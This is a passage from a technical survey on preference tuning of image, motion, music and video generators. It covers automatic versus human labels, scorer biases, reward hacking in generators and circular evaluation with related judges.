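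$$s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding rankers shrinks the second term but not the first. The ranker in an earlier example picked the better of two motions only 60% of the time. The average of five such rankers is right 70% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 63% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even a hundred rankers would reach only 64%.

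Shared errors also weaken the agreement rule. Two rankers that are each right on 70% of pairs, with independent errors, agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If shared errors raise their agreement to 80% of pairs, they are right on only 75% of the pairs they agree on. Frequent agreement can therefore mean that the second ranker adds little.

Many image scorers started from CLIP, including PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS, another scorer trained on human choices. If CLIP's features barely encode which animal is chasing which, all three may miss the same mistake. Similarly, TMR and Guo's encoders usually learn from the same HumanML3D captions, and Tango 2's two CLAP checkpoints belong to one model family. A vision-language judge or a direct measurement of foot sliding is more likely to add new information.

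Pilot data with human labels can show how often two rankers are wrong on the same pairs. If each is wrong on 30% of pairs and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 9% of pairs. If both are wrong on the same 25% of pairs, the developer might as well use the cheaper one alone.

### Combined scorers for images

Wallace, Dang and colleagues included a small experiment with AI feedback in the 2023 paper that introduced Diffusion-DPO. They used scoring models, one at a time, to pick the winners in existing image pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Tuning on PickScore's labels worked better than tuning on the original human votes. PickScore was trained on those same votes, so its labels probably smoothed out some inconsistencies between individual voters.

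For their Syn-Pic dataset, Karthik and colleagues also generated new images. Four generators (SDXL, SD3-Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade) each made one image for each of 58,000 prompts. Five scorers (HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward) then compared each prompt's four images in pairs. An image's final score $\phi$ is the share of its 15 comparisons that it won.

Their training method, RankDPO, uses all six pairs for each prompt. It multiplies the DPO loss for images $i$ and $j$ by

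$$\Delta_{ij}=\left|2^{\phi_i}-2^{\phi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\tau$ is the image's rank, starting at 1 for the best. If the four images have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the pair of best and worst gets about 18 times the weight of the middle pair. The top two images get 7.5 times the weight of the bottom two, although both pairs differ by 0.3. A mistake about the best image therefore costs the generator more than one about the worst.

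The table shows how the choice of labels affected SDXL's scores on a benchmark of long prompts. Question-answering models scored how well the images matched the prompts, and a multimodal language model scored visual quality.

| Training labels | Match with prompt | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| none | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| random | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| human votes, on Pick-a-Pic v2 images | 76.74 | 0.74 |
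| HPSv2.1 alone | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| five scorers | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| five scorers, ranked loss | 79.26 | 0.81 |
| five scorers, ranked loss, SDXL images only | 78.40 | 0.74 |

Using five scorers instead of one improved the match with the prompt by 0.8 points and slightly lowered visual quality. The ranked loss added another 0.4 points. Both gains are small compared with the 3.4 points from HPSv2.1 alone. Small gains would be expected if the scorers share many of their errors.

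The human votes apply to different and mostly older images, so their row doesn't show that people label worse than models. The images matter, since random labels gave almost half the improvement in prompt match that the human votes gave, and most of the gain in visual quality disappeared when all the images came from SDXL. In MoDiPO, by contrast, adding motions from a weaker generator didn't help.

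Lee and colleagues used only images from the generator they were tuning, 16 for each of 100,000 prompts. They scored the images with MPS for general preference, VQAScore for the match with the prompt, and VILA for aesthetics. VILA does not use the prompt. After plain DPO on VILA's labels alone, SDXL beat its untuned version in 82% of comparisons scored by VILA but only 46% of those scored by VQAScore.

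To balance the scorers, Lee and colleagues choose winners from the images that no other image beats on all three scores, and losers from those that beat no other image on all three. A winner doesn't have to beat its particular loser on every score, so this keeps more pairs than requiring agreement. They also replace the DPO loss with

$$\mathcal{L}=\big(R_w-R_l-\beta(h_w-h_l)\big)^2$$

where $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the average win rates of the winner and loser, and $h$ is the log-ratio between the tuned generator and the reference model, which they estimate from denoising errors. A pair with win rates of 0.9 and 0.2 has a target gap of 0.7, while a near-tie with 0.55 and 0.45 has a target of only 0.1. Plain DPO would keep widening both gaps.

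Compared with summing the win rates and taking the best and worst image, this selection raised SDXL's success rate on VILA from 75.0% to 79.2% and left it at 61.2% on MPS. The improvement from tuning was much smaller when judged by people than when measured by the labelling scorers. Five people judged each of 200 image pairs, and the tuned SDXL received 54.5% of the votes against the untuned version and 52.0% against an SDXL tuned on Pick-a-Pic's human votes. With 1,000 votes per test, the margin of error is at least three points, so the second result could be a tie.

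### Human and automatic labels for the same music

The most direct comparison of human and automatic labels comes from music. Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MR-FLOWDPO*, tuned music generators using three scores:

- CLAP similarity between the music and the text.
- Production quality, from a model trained on human ratings of 500 hours of audio.
- Semantic consistency, from a HuBERT model that they trained on music. HuBERT learns to predict hidden stretches of audio, and the score measures how confidently the model assigns each moment of a piece to one of 1,024 learned sound categories.

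The winner of a pair must lead on all three axes. Its lead must exceed 95% of the differences between pairs on one main axis, and the median difference on the other two. If the three scores were unrelated, only about 0.3% of random pairs would pass for a given main axis, so the method needs many candidates. Ziv and colleagues generated 16 pieces for each of 20,000 prompts and kept 90,000 pairs, a third for each main axis. They also set an upper limit on semantic consistency, because silence and noise often scored highly on it.

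Dropping the requirement on the other two axes made the results less balanced. Production quality fell from 8.26 to 7.99, and the tempo varied more within each piece, but the Fréchet Audio Distance improved from 1.76 to 0.76.

To compare their rule with human judgement, Ziv and colleagues collected 32,000 human-labelled pairs and then applied the rule to the same pool of samples. Enjoyment in the table is another score from the model that rates production quality. It estimates how much people would enjoy the music and was not used in the labelling.

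| Training pairs | Production quality | Enjoyment | CLAP score | Fréchet Audio Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 human-labelled | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 32,000 automatic | 7.90 | 7.11 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90,000 automatic, from a larger pool | 8.08 | 7.31 | 0.38 | 1.23 |

Ziv and colleagues conclude that human labels brought no improvement over automatic ones. With 32,000 pairs each, the model trained on automatic labels scores better only on production quality, which helped choose those pairs. The model trained on human labels scores slightly better on enjoyment and Fréchet distance, the two measures that had no role in the labelling. All of these metrics are automatic, and the listening tests did not include the model trained on human labels. The experiment therefore suggests that the two models perform roughly equally on these metrics, but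 it does not show that listeners would hear no difference.

Listeners compared the final generator, tuned on 90,000 automatically labeled pairs, with its untuned version. The tuned generator's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12 points. Automatic labels can evidently improve music generation without new human votes, but this result depended on a quality scorer trained on human ratings. It may not extend to motion generators, where such scorers are fewer and less reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

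### A few thousand human pairs for motion

In *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the InstructMotion dataset by having six graduate students label 3,528 pairs of motions generated by MotionGPT. For each pair, the students chose the motion that better fitted the prompt and recorded how clear the difference was.

| Judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
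| much better | 996 |
| better | 607 |
| slightly better | 497 |
| negligibly better or unsure | 116 |
| skipped, because neither motion was realistic | 1,312 |

In a test on 50 pairs, the students agreed on 84%, far above the 65% agreement in ImageReward, though the prompts and instructions also differed. Sheng and colleagues found it important to recruit people who already knew generative models.

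They first trained a reward model on the labels, but it memorised the training pairs. Its loss on them fell to zero while its loss on the validation pairs rose. When they used it for reinforcement learning, MotionGPT learned to produce motions that the reward model scored highly but the original model gave very low probability. DPO worked better with the same labels, raising top-1 R-Precision from 0.405 to 0.426, compared with 0.415 for the reward model. FID got worse with both methods, from 0.178 to about 0.22, and DPO also made the motions for each prompt less varied. Even so, two students who compared outputs for 50 new prompts preferred the DPO version on average.

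The best version of the loss was IPO, a variant of DPO that gives every pair a fixed target gap and so resembles the loss that Lee and colleagues use. Sheng and colleagues also trained with LoRA. Without it, R-Precision fell to 0.394, below the untuned generator's.

Most of the improvement came from the pairs labelled "much better". More labels of the same kind added little. R-Precision was already 0.422 with a fifth of the data (probably about 400 pairs) and varied between 0.417 and 0.421 with 40% to 80% of the data. A developer with a similar generator might therefore gain more from clearer pairs than from more pairs.

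*HY-Motion 1.0* (Tencent Hunyuan 3D Digital Human Team, 2025) used human labels first and then an automatic ranker. Annotators labelled 40,000 pairs, and the team ran DPO on the 9,228 that had a clear winner, so it paid for more than four labelled pairs for each one it used. The team then continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combines the score of a custom TMR model with penalties for sliding feet and drift of the body's root position. This order makes sense, since people can judge overall quality while a formula can measure foot sliding in every new motion. But the paper doesn't test either stage alone, so it's unclear how much the human labels contributed.

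### Extending human labels with a reward model

A developer can also use a small set of human labels to train a ranker for the rest of the data. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *LeVo* for a generator of complete songs. They produced several versions of a song for each of 20,000 sets of lyrics and had people rank the versions for 4,000 of those sets. They trained a reward model for musicality on the pairs where raters largely agreed, then used it to label all the songs. They selected pairs whose scores differed by at least a minimum gap, set so that more than 80% of the selected pairs were correct. This left about 60,000 pairs.

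Human annotators did not judge qualities that software could check. Speech recognition software counted wrongly sung sounds, and a music retrieval model measured how well each song matched its description or reference recording.

Lei and colleagues then combined these preferences in the generator's weights instead of in the labels. They tuned one copy of the generator for musicality, one for the lyrics and one for the description, and averaged the three sets of weights. The averaged generator got 7.2% of the sung sounds wrong, compared with 10.6% before tuning and 7.5% for one generator trained on all the pairs together. Averaging also lets a developer change the balance later without retraining. Its advantage may not be general. When Lee and colleagues tested a similar method on images, it did slightly worse on most measures than training on their combined pairs.

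Ten music professionals rated the songs on a scale from 1 to 5. Overall quality rose from 3.18 without DPO to 3.42 with it, and the accuracy of the lyrics rose from 3.18 to 3.38. Sound quality barely changed. The test covers all three kinds of preference together, so it doesn't show how much the human rankings added.

The reward model that worked in LeVo labelled far more generated songs than Sheng and colleagues had motions, and it didn't have to score the output of a generator that was learning to exploit it. Labelling a fixed set of outputs is safer in this respect because the generator can't search for new ones that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

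### When both outputs are poor

A correct human label can still be of little use when both outputs are bad. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows preferred images from Pick-a-Pic v2 that have visible artefacts or unnatural colours. The label means only that the other image was worse. The same problem arises in motion generation. The students who labelled InstructMotion skipped the pairs for 37% of the prompts because both outputs failed. Forcing them to choose would have added more than a thousand winners that nobody considered realistic.

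Chen and colleagues therefore use professional photographs as winners. They make each loser by having an older image generator redraw the most eye-catching part of the photograph. The rest of the image stays the same, so the generator being trained can learn exactly what to avoid. Before training on these pairs, they bring its output closer to real photographs in general, because DPO can be unstable when the winners differ greatly from that output.

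They report that training with only 512 such pairs gave results comparable to those of existing preference methods on several automatic metrics. The approach also improved generators already tuned on preferences. The evidence that people prefer the resulting images is weaker, because a generator can become more photographic without becoming more appealing, and some prompts ask for a drawing.

For motion, the equivalent would be to take a recording and make the feet slide, or remove the last action. SoPo already uses recordings as winners, but its losers are newly generated motions that can differ from them in many ways. Damaged recordings would isolate one fault at a time and need no human label. They can't replace all other pairs, though, because they cover only faults the developer has thought of.

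### Dividing a labelling budget

Price alone nearly always favours automatic labels. If a label is correct with probability $p$, the number of labels needed for a given certainty grows roughly with $1/(2p-1)^2$. Annotators who agree on 65% of pairs are right about 77% of the time, as estimated earlier, so one human label is worth about two labels from a ranker that is right 70% of the time, or about seven and a half from one that is right 60% of the time. Karthik and colleagues estimate that human labels cost about 250 times as much as automatic ones. At that price, even a ranker that is right only 52% of the time would cost less for the same certainty.

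This calculation assumes that errors are random. If a ranker can't tell left from right, a million of its labels won't teach the generator the difference. Human labels are therefore most valuable where the ranker fails systematically, and a developer has to find those cases first. With money for 4,000 human judgements, for example, the budget could look like this:

1. **Spend 800 on testing the rankers.** This pays for the pilot described earlier, with two people judging each of 400 pairs. None of these pairs enters the training data. With several rankers, the pilot should also show how often they make the same mistake.
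2. **Reserve 800 for comparing the finished generator with the untuned one.** Without this comparison, the developer can't tell whether a higher score means better output, as the gap between scorers and raters in Lee and colleagues' study shows.
3. **Spend most of the remaining 2,400 where the rankers are weak.** These are prompts on which they agree with people little better than chance, and pairs on which they contradict each other. About a fifth of this money should go to random pairs on which the rankers agree, because shared errors are invisible otherwise. A quick check should remove pairs in which both outputs fail.
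4. **Label everything else automatically.** Where software can measure a fault directly, or the developer can create it in a recording, there is no reason to pay people to find it.

The 2,400 judgements would give 1,200 pairs with two raters each. With so few pairs, using the labels directly in DPO is safer than training a reward model, given what happened in InstructMotion. MotionCritic shows that a reward model can learn from about 50,000 pairs, but no study here establishes the minimum. A developer training one should hold back some human labels and stop training if the model's accuracy on them begins to fall.

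Before buying more labels, the developer can tune the generator once with half of the human pairs and once with all of them. If people can't tell the two versions apart, the developer should spend the money on different prompts or better candidates instead.

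## How a ranker's biases enter the trained model

Many of a ranker's errors are systematic, although the budget calculation in the previous section treated them as random. A ranker that favors an irrelevant trait does so in every pair, and the generator learns that trait along with everything else in the labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose people prefer output A to output B with probability $P$, and chance flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the outputs contain. The labels then favour A with probability

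$$P'=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)P,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P'-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(P-\tfrac12\right)$$

If 20% of the labels are randomly flipped, an 80% preference for A shrinks to 68%. At the first DPO update all pairs have the same weight, so the average update points in the same direction as with clean labels and is 60% as long. At 50% flips the average update is zero, and beyond that it would point in the opposite direction. This fits the DenseDPO result that randomly flipping a fifth of the human labels did little harm.

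A ranker never flips labels by chance, but its errors act like random flips when they are unrelated to any trait the generator could learn to produce. A ranker that can't detect the order of events comes close to this, because its labels don't teach the generator either the right order or a wrong one. If a ranker instead rewards an irrelevant trait, it biases every pair that differs in that trait in the same direction, so a larger dataset only teaches the trait more reliably.

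### How a small bonus grows

Suppose half of a generator's walking figures swing their arms widely, and people have no preference about arm swing. Differences in quality between two motions for the same prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The ranker measures quality perfectly but adds 0.5 to the score of any motion with wide arm swings.

When only one of two motions has the trait, it wins unless the other is better by more than 0.5. That happens in $\Phi(0.5)$ = 69% of such pairs. The matching log-odds are $\log(0.69/0.31)$ = 0.81, which is the reward gap that the Bradley-Terry model would infer from this win rate. In the DPO optimum, the reference model's probabilities are multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the trait has a share $s$ of the reference model's outputs, its share $s'$ after tuning therefore satisfies

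$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\,e^{0.81/\beta}$$

| Share before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 36% | 99.7% |

At β = 1 the generator reproduces the ranker's bias, and at smaller values it exaggerates it.

The calculation assumes that arm swings are unrelated to quality, that the pairs are random, that the generator learns nothing else from the labels and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, training stops before the optimum, which keeps the share lower. But this ranker's labels never flip, so a generator that also learned to recognise quality could keep widening the reward gaps, which would raise the share further.

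Choosing pairs with large score gaps makes labels more accurate overall, but it strengthens this bias, because a large gap is more likely when the bonus for wide arm swings adds to a difference in quality than when it offsets one. If the developer pairs the best and worst of four candidates, the motion with wide arm swings wins about 81% of the pairs in which only one motion has them. With eight candidates, it wins about 89%.

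### Race and gender in image scorers

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, looked for such bonuses in widely used image scorers. They took sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. They used PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP to score each picture against prompts that named an occupation or a quality such as "honest". A scorer that measured only image quality would give all the pictures in a set about the same score.

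Gender affected scores most when prompts named an occupation, as an average of 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps did. The gaps generally followed US labour statistics, with pictures of each gender scoring higher in occupations where that gender is the majority. The scorers also favoured men in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but the reverse did not hold. The gaps were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplace backgrounds.

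HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". Like the fixed bonus for arm swings, this bias doesn't depend on the prompt. VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones, which is closer to a stereotype.

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested the scorers under optimisation using ReNO. Over 100 steps, this method adjusts the random noise from which an image starts so that the finished image scores higher, while leaving the generator's weights unchanged. They applied it to three fast generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

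In the first experiment, the prompts asked for full-body photos of men or women, most of them in everyday situations such as riding a bike. A classifier checked the images for sexual content before and after optimisation for PickScore. The optimisation raised the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

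The second experiment used prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender, such as one for a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. The researchers first searched for starting noise that made the generator show, for example, an Asian woman, and then optimised the image. They classified each person's apparent race and gender by comparing the image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. The table gives the share of people initially classified as non-White who were classified as White after optimisation.

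| Scorer used for optimisation | Non-White to White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Nearly all the people who started out White stayed White. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women became men.

Some of this drift may come from the generators. If a generator usually depicts doctors as White men, almost any change to specially chosen noise could move the image back towards that default. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the scores. Non-White people then kept their appearance more often, so the scorers evidently influence the direction of the drift. The size of the effect is less certain, because the classifier relies on CLIP embeddings and HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP. Because the generator's weights were frozen, the experiment measures how strongly a scorer shifts single images, not how far a generator tuned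 on the scorer's labels would move.

### From human votes to tuned video generators

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned generators and measured bias at each stage, from the human votes to the finished videos.

Cai and colleagues started with two sets of human votes on images, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, and selected the comparisons between a man and a woman. Voters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2 and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. Neither count is strong evidence, because coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and about 48% of the time for Pick-a-Pic. They also report a strong preference for White people, at 43% and 40%, but these figures probably depend on how often White people appear in the datasets.

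The bias is much clearer in one of the scorers trained on such votes. The researchers generated images of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, then scored them against prompts that didn't mention gender. CLIP, the pretrained model that all the scorers started from, scored images of women 0.07 standard deviations higher than images of men. HPSv2.0, which was trained on HPDv2, scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher. If the scores are roughly normal, an image of a man would outscore an image of a woman in about two thirds of comparisons. HPSv2.1 and PickScore stayed close to CLIP, with no statistically significant average change. Training on human choices can therefore introduce a bias that the pretrained model lacked.

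In the last stage, the researchers used the scorers to tune a video generator derived from VideoCrafter2. Training directly raised the scores of the video frames, without preference pairs. The prompts named an ethnic group and an activity but no gender, and three vision-language models classified the people in the videos. The researchers trained the last two scorers in the table on deliberately biased labels.

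| Scorer used for tuning | Scorer's preference for men, in standard deviations | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| trained on labels in which men always win | +1.53 | 98% |
| trained on labels in which women always win | −0.74 | 65% |

The generator showed men 90% of the time before any preference tuning. The original training videos show slightly more women than men in these activities, so they don't explain the skew. Cai and colleagues suspect it came from the image model the video generator was built on.

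The last two rows come close to a direct test of systematic label error. Each dataset contained 2.94 million pairs showing a man and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing, plus about 540,000 ordinary pairs. Tuning with the first scorer raised the odds of a man about fivefold, and tuning with the second cut them about fivefold. This matches the trait formula, in which a reward multiplies the reference model's odds. The formula also explains why men remained the majority after tuning on labels in which women always won, since the odds had started at nine to one in favor of a man.

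With the ready-made scorers, tuning moved the share of men in the direction each scorer favoured, but by amounts unrelated to the strength of its preference. HPSv2.1 was almost neutral, yet tuning with it reduced the share of men more than tuning with the scorer trained to favour women. In T2V-Turbo, another generator built on VideoCrafter2, the share of men instead rose from 88% to 92% after tuning with HPSv2.1 and two other scorers. A scorer's average preference on test images therefore does not reliably predict the effect of tuning.

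Cai and colleagues define an ethnic group's score as its share of the videos minus one seventh, which can't fall below −0.14, but many of the published scores do. The scores make sense if the baseline is instead an equal share among only the groups that appeared, since they then correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 420. On this reading, White people appeared in 89% of the videos before tuning, and in 87% with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. The White score's drop from 0.64 to 0.37 with HPSv2.0 comes almost entirely from the change in baseline. However, the few Black and East Asian people, who appeared in 12 videos before tuning, disappeared with both versions of HPS.

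The two studies also disagree about HPS. It ranked White people highest in the tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, but HPSv2.0 scored them slightly below average in the tests by Cai and colleagues. The studies used different pictures and prompts, so a developer should measure a scorer's bias on the outputs and prompts it will label.

Tuning also made the people in the videos more consistent. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos in which the person's apparent gender never changed between frames rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. This improves the videos, but it also removes inconsistencies that might have alerted a viewer to a problem.

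### Higher scores, worse outputs

A bias like the one toward arm swings grows steadily during tuning. Other errors have almost no effect at first and later dominate the outputs. This is called reward hacking, where the ranker's score keeps rising while the outputs, as judged by humans, stop improving or get worse.

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, show how a scorer's biases enter a fast image generator. They tuned the generator to maximise the scorer's output minus a penalty for departing from the reference model, training for 10,000 steps at each of several values of the penalty's weight, β. With a large β, the scorer's predictions nearly matched actual human preference. As β fell, both rose, but the predictions rose faster. Human preference peaked at a β of 0.0001 and then declined, while the predictions kept rising. Below that value, the images were noisy and their scores inflated.

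The DPO optimum can produce the same shape. Suppose about 75% of the reference model's outputs are ordinary and 25% are good, and both the ranker and people score ordinary outputs 0 and good ones 1. One output in 10,000 has a strange fault, and the ranker scores that output 2 while people score it −1.

| β | Good outputs | Faulty outputs | Ranker's average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
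| 1 | 48% | 0.05% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 5.5% | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 1.90 | −0.80 |

At first, nearly all the gain in score comes from making good outputs more common. Once few ordinary outputs remain, the only way to raise the score is to produce more faulty ones. Such a rare fault could easily escape every check before training, since a pilot with 400 pairs has only about an 8% chance of containing an example.

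*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of images that lost their subject when optimised for a reward. An existing method optimised an image of a fly for a high aesthetic score, and the result scored well but contained no fly. With a reward for dark images, the same method produced an almost black picture that left out the white cat in the prompt.

### What the usual remedies can remove

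The most direct remedy is a stronger pull toward the reference model, which works best against rare faults. In the table above, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts faulty outputs from 90% to 5.5%. A stronger pull works poorly against common traits because it holds back improvements as well as biases. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share of wide arm swings from 83% to 69%, but it also lowers the share of good outputs from 71% to 48%. It also preserves any skew that the reference model already had, such as the 90% men in the video generator.

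In Shekhar and Zhang's experiments, a generator tuned on HPSv2 scored 0.30 on ImageReward without a penalty and 0.65 with one based on KL divergence. The penalty also raised the PickScore and CLIP scores, and lowered only an aesthetic score. However, a developer can't copy β from another setup, because their best values ranged from 0.00005 to 2,000 depending on how they measured the distance between the two models.

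A penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. ReNO and similar methods can limit how far the starting noise moves, but Zhai and colleagues point out that a tiny change in noise can produce a completely different image. They instead penalised changes in the distribution of the output images, and people preferred their results to those of a noise-limited method in 80% of comparisons. Like ReNO, their method optimises individual images and doesn't tune the generator.

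Early stopping needs no change to the training method. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned an image generator on CLIP's score alone and tracked a separate scorer of human preference, called HP. After 200 steps, CLIP's score had risen by 3.4% and HP had barely changed. After 400, CLIP's score was up by 7.3% and HP was down by 4.4%. Stopping at 200 steps would have kept almost half of the gain in CLIP's score with almost no effect on HP. But to know when to stop, the developer needs a second measure that detects the fault. Early stopping is also little use against a bias like the one for arm swings, which grows from the first update.

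Pairwise rewards replace each output's score with the share of comparisons it wins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose them in *Pref-GRPO* for a type of reinforcement learning that generates several images per prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the standard deviation. If four images score 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803, this step gives them the same training weights as scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues blame this amplification of tiny differences for the reward hacking they saw when tuning the generator FLUX.1-dev. Tuning on HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, and tuning on another scorer, UnifiedReward, produced unnaturally dark ones.

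With pairwise rewards these faults did not appear, and the generator's score on a benchmark of prompt following rose from 61.3 to 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the best ordinary scorer. Another model, rather than people, judged that benchmark. The explanation is also incomplete, because if a judge orders four nearly identical images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and after normalisation the training weights are the same as before. Some of the improvement may come from the judge, a reasoning model that compares two images side by side, while the other runs used simpler scorers. Win rates prevent a single inflated score from dominating, but they don't remove a systematic preference. The motion with wide arm swings still wins 69% of its comparisons, and if a judge favours dark images, the darkest one can win them all.

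Combining several scorers can reduce a bias that only one of them has. Suppose five scorers measure quality equally well and one adds the bonus of 0.5 for arm swings. The average bonus is 0.1, the trait wins 54% of pairs, and its share at β = 0.5 rises from 50% to 58% instead of 83%. If all five add the bonus, averaging changes nothing. Image scorers seem to share some faults. When Wang and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2, the oversaturation decreased but didn't disappear. The generator tuned on HPSv2 alone produced oversaturated images, yet it scored higher than the untuned one on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer.

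A weak scorer can even make a combination worse. Ba and colleagues tested how often their four scorers predicted human choices between images. CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP, about 88%. Training on weighted sums of all four still deteriorated severely. Their method gives each prompt its own target, based on the best scores among 50 images generated beforehand, and training stops trying to raise an image's scores once it reaches that target. A vision-language model also monitors training for early signs of collapse and removes the scorer responsible.

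In a study with ten annotators, this method won 80% of comparisons against a weighted sum of the four scorers, but only 61% against tuning on HP alone. Annotators didn't compare those two alternatives directly, but the difference suggests that one good scorer is better than a sum that includes poor ones.

When the developer knows about a trait and can detect it, changing the pairs is more effective than any of these remedies. The developer can keep only pairs in which both outputs have the trait or both lack it. For a trait found in half of the outputs, this discards about half of the random pairs, and the remaining labels no longer reward the trait. This filtering stops tuning from adding to a skew but does not correct one that the generator already has. Correcting it requires labels biased in the opposite direction, like those in which women always won. The developer must then decide what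 share of outputs should have the trait, and Cai and colleagues advise consulting the affected communities first.

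## Evaluating the result and releasing a benchmark

An evaluation of a tuned generator should be able to reveal errors that came from its training labels. Many published evaluations can't because they are circular. They score the generator with the ranker that labelled its training data, or a closely related one, so they count the ranker's errors as improvements.

### Degrees of circular evaluation

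The most direct form uses the same ranker for the labels and the final score, as MoDiPO did on KIT-ML. A higher score then shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the outputs improved, because a learned quirk such as wide arm swings can also raise it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *IRG-MotionLLM*, present a language model that generates a motion, assesses it in words and then refines it. In the last stage of training, they reward the finished motion $m$ for its closeness to the text $t$ under Guo's encoders:

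$$r=-\lVert E_t(t)-E_m(m)\rVert^2$$

Here $E_t$ and $E_m$ are the text and motion encoders. Multimodal distance and R-Precision both depend on this distance. A second reward pulls each motion's embedding towards the real recording's embedding, which should also lower FID. All three standard metrics therefore measure something close to what the training optimised. Li, Yang and colleagues also report gains with a second evaluator, so the improvement is not confined to Guo's encoders. But motion evaluators are usually trained on the same recordings, as the MARDM evaluator was.

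A looser form of circularity arises when the ranker and the evaluator are different models with the same architecture or training data. They give different scores but tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) measured how much such a relationship matters for language models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the two copies against each other.

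The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If a student's own judge gives it a win rate of 62% and the other judge gives it 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
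| same model | 23.6% |
| one developed from the other | 19.3% |
| same family and series | 8.9% |
| same family, different series | 2.8% |

The students in this experiment imitated a model's answers, so the figures may differ for generators tuned on a ranker's preferences. The score also doesn't capture preferences that both judges share. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the judges, the score was −0.1%, which could mean that neither favoured its student or that the two models have similar preferences.

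Two scorers can also share only their human training data. If a developer labels with one scorer trained on Pick-a-Pic votes and evaluates with another trained on the same votes, a better score rules out flaws peculiar to one network as the cause. It can't reveal a bias in the votes, because both scorers may have learned it.

Comparing results on several kinds of metric makes narrow gains easier to spot. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on tuning the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on various rewards. When the reward came from an object detector, the detector's score rose steadily, while scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. PickScore and VQAScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

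*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) has a cleaner design because its training reward comes from software that reads the text in generated images, while three other evaluators, including HPSv3, are used only at test time. The human check is much weaker because one of the paper's authors judged images for only 30 prompts, which leaves a margin of error of about 18 points even if the author was impartial.

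### Raters against R-Precision

*DiMo* directly tests whether the standard motion evaluator agrees with people. The paper presents a generator, also called DiMo, that turns text into motion and describes motion in text. Raters saw a prompt with two or three animations side by side, in random order and without source names, and picked the motion that best fitted the text.

| Source of the motion | Top-1 R-Precision | FID | Chosen over real motion | Chosen from three generators |
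|---|---|---|---|---|
| real recordings | 0.511 | 0.002 | – | – |
| MotionGPT-3 | 0.553 | 0.208 | 26% | 32.8% |
| DiMo | 0.528 | 0.047 | 40% | 39.6% |
| MotionGPT | 0.492 | 0.232 | – | 27.6% |

R-Precision ranks both MotionGPT-3 and DiMo above real motion, but raters preferred real motion to MotionGPT-3 by 74% to 26%, and to DiMo by 60% to 40%. Each comparison used 200 samples, so the margins of error are six to seven points if the choices were independent. Both preferences for real motion differ from an even split by more than that.

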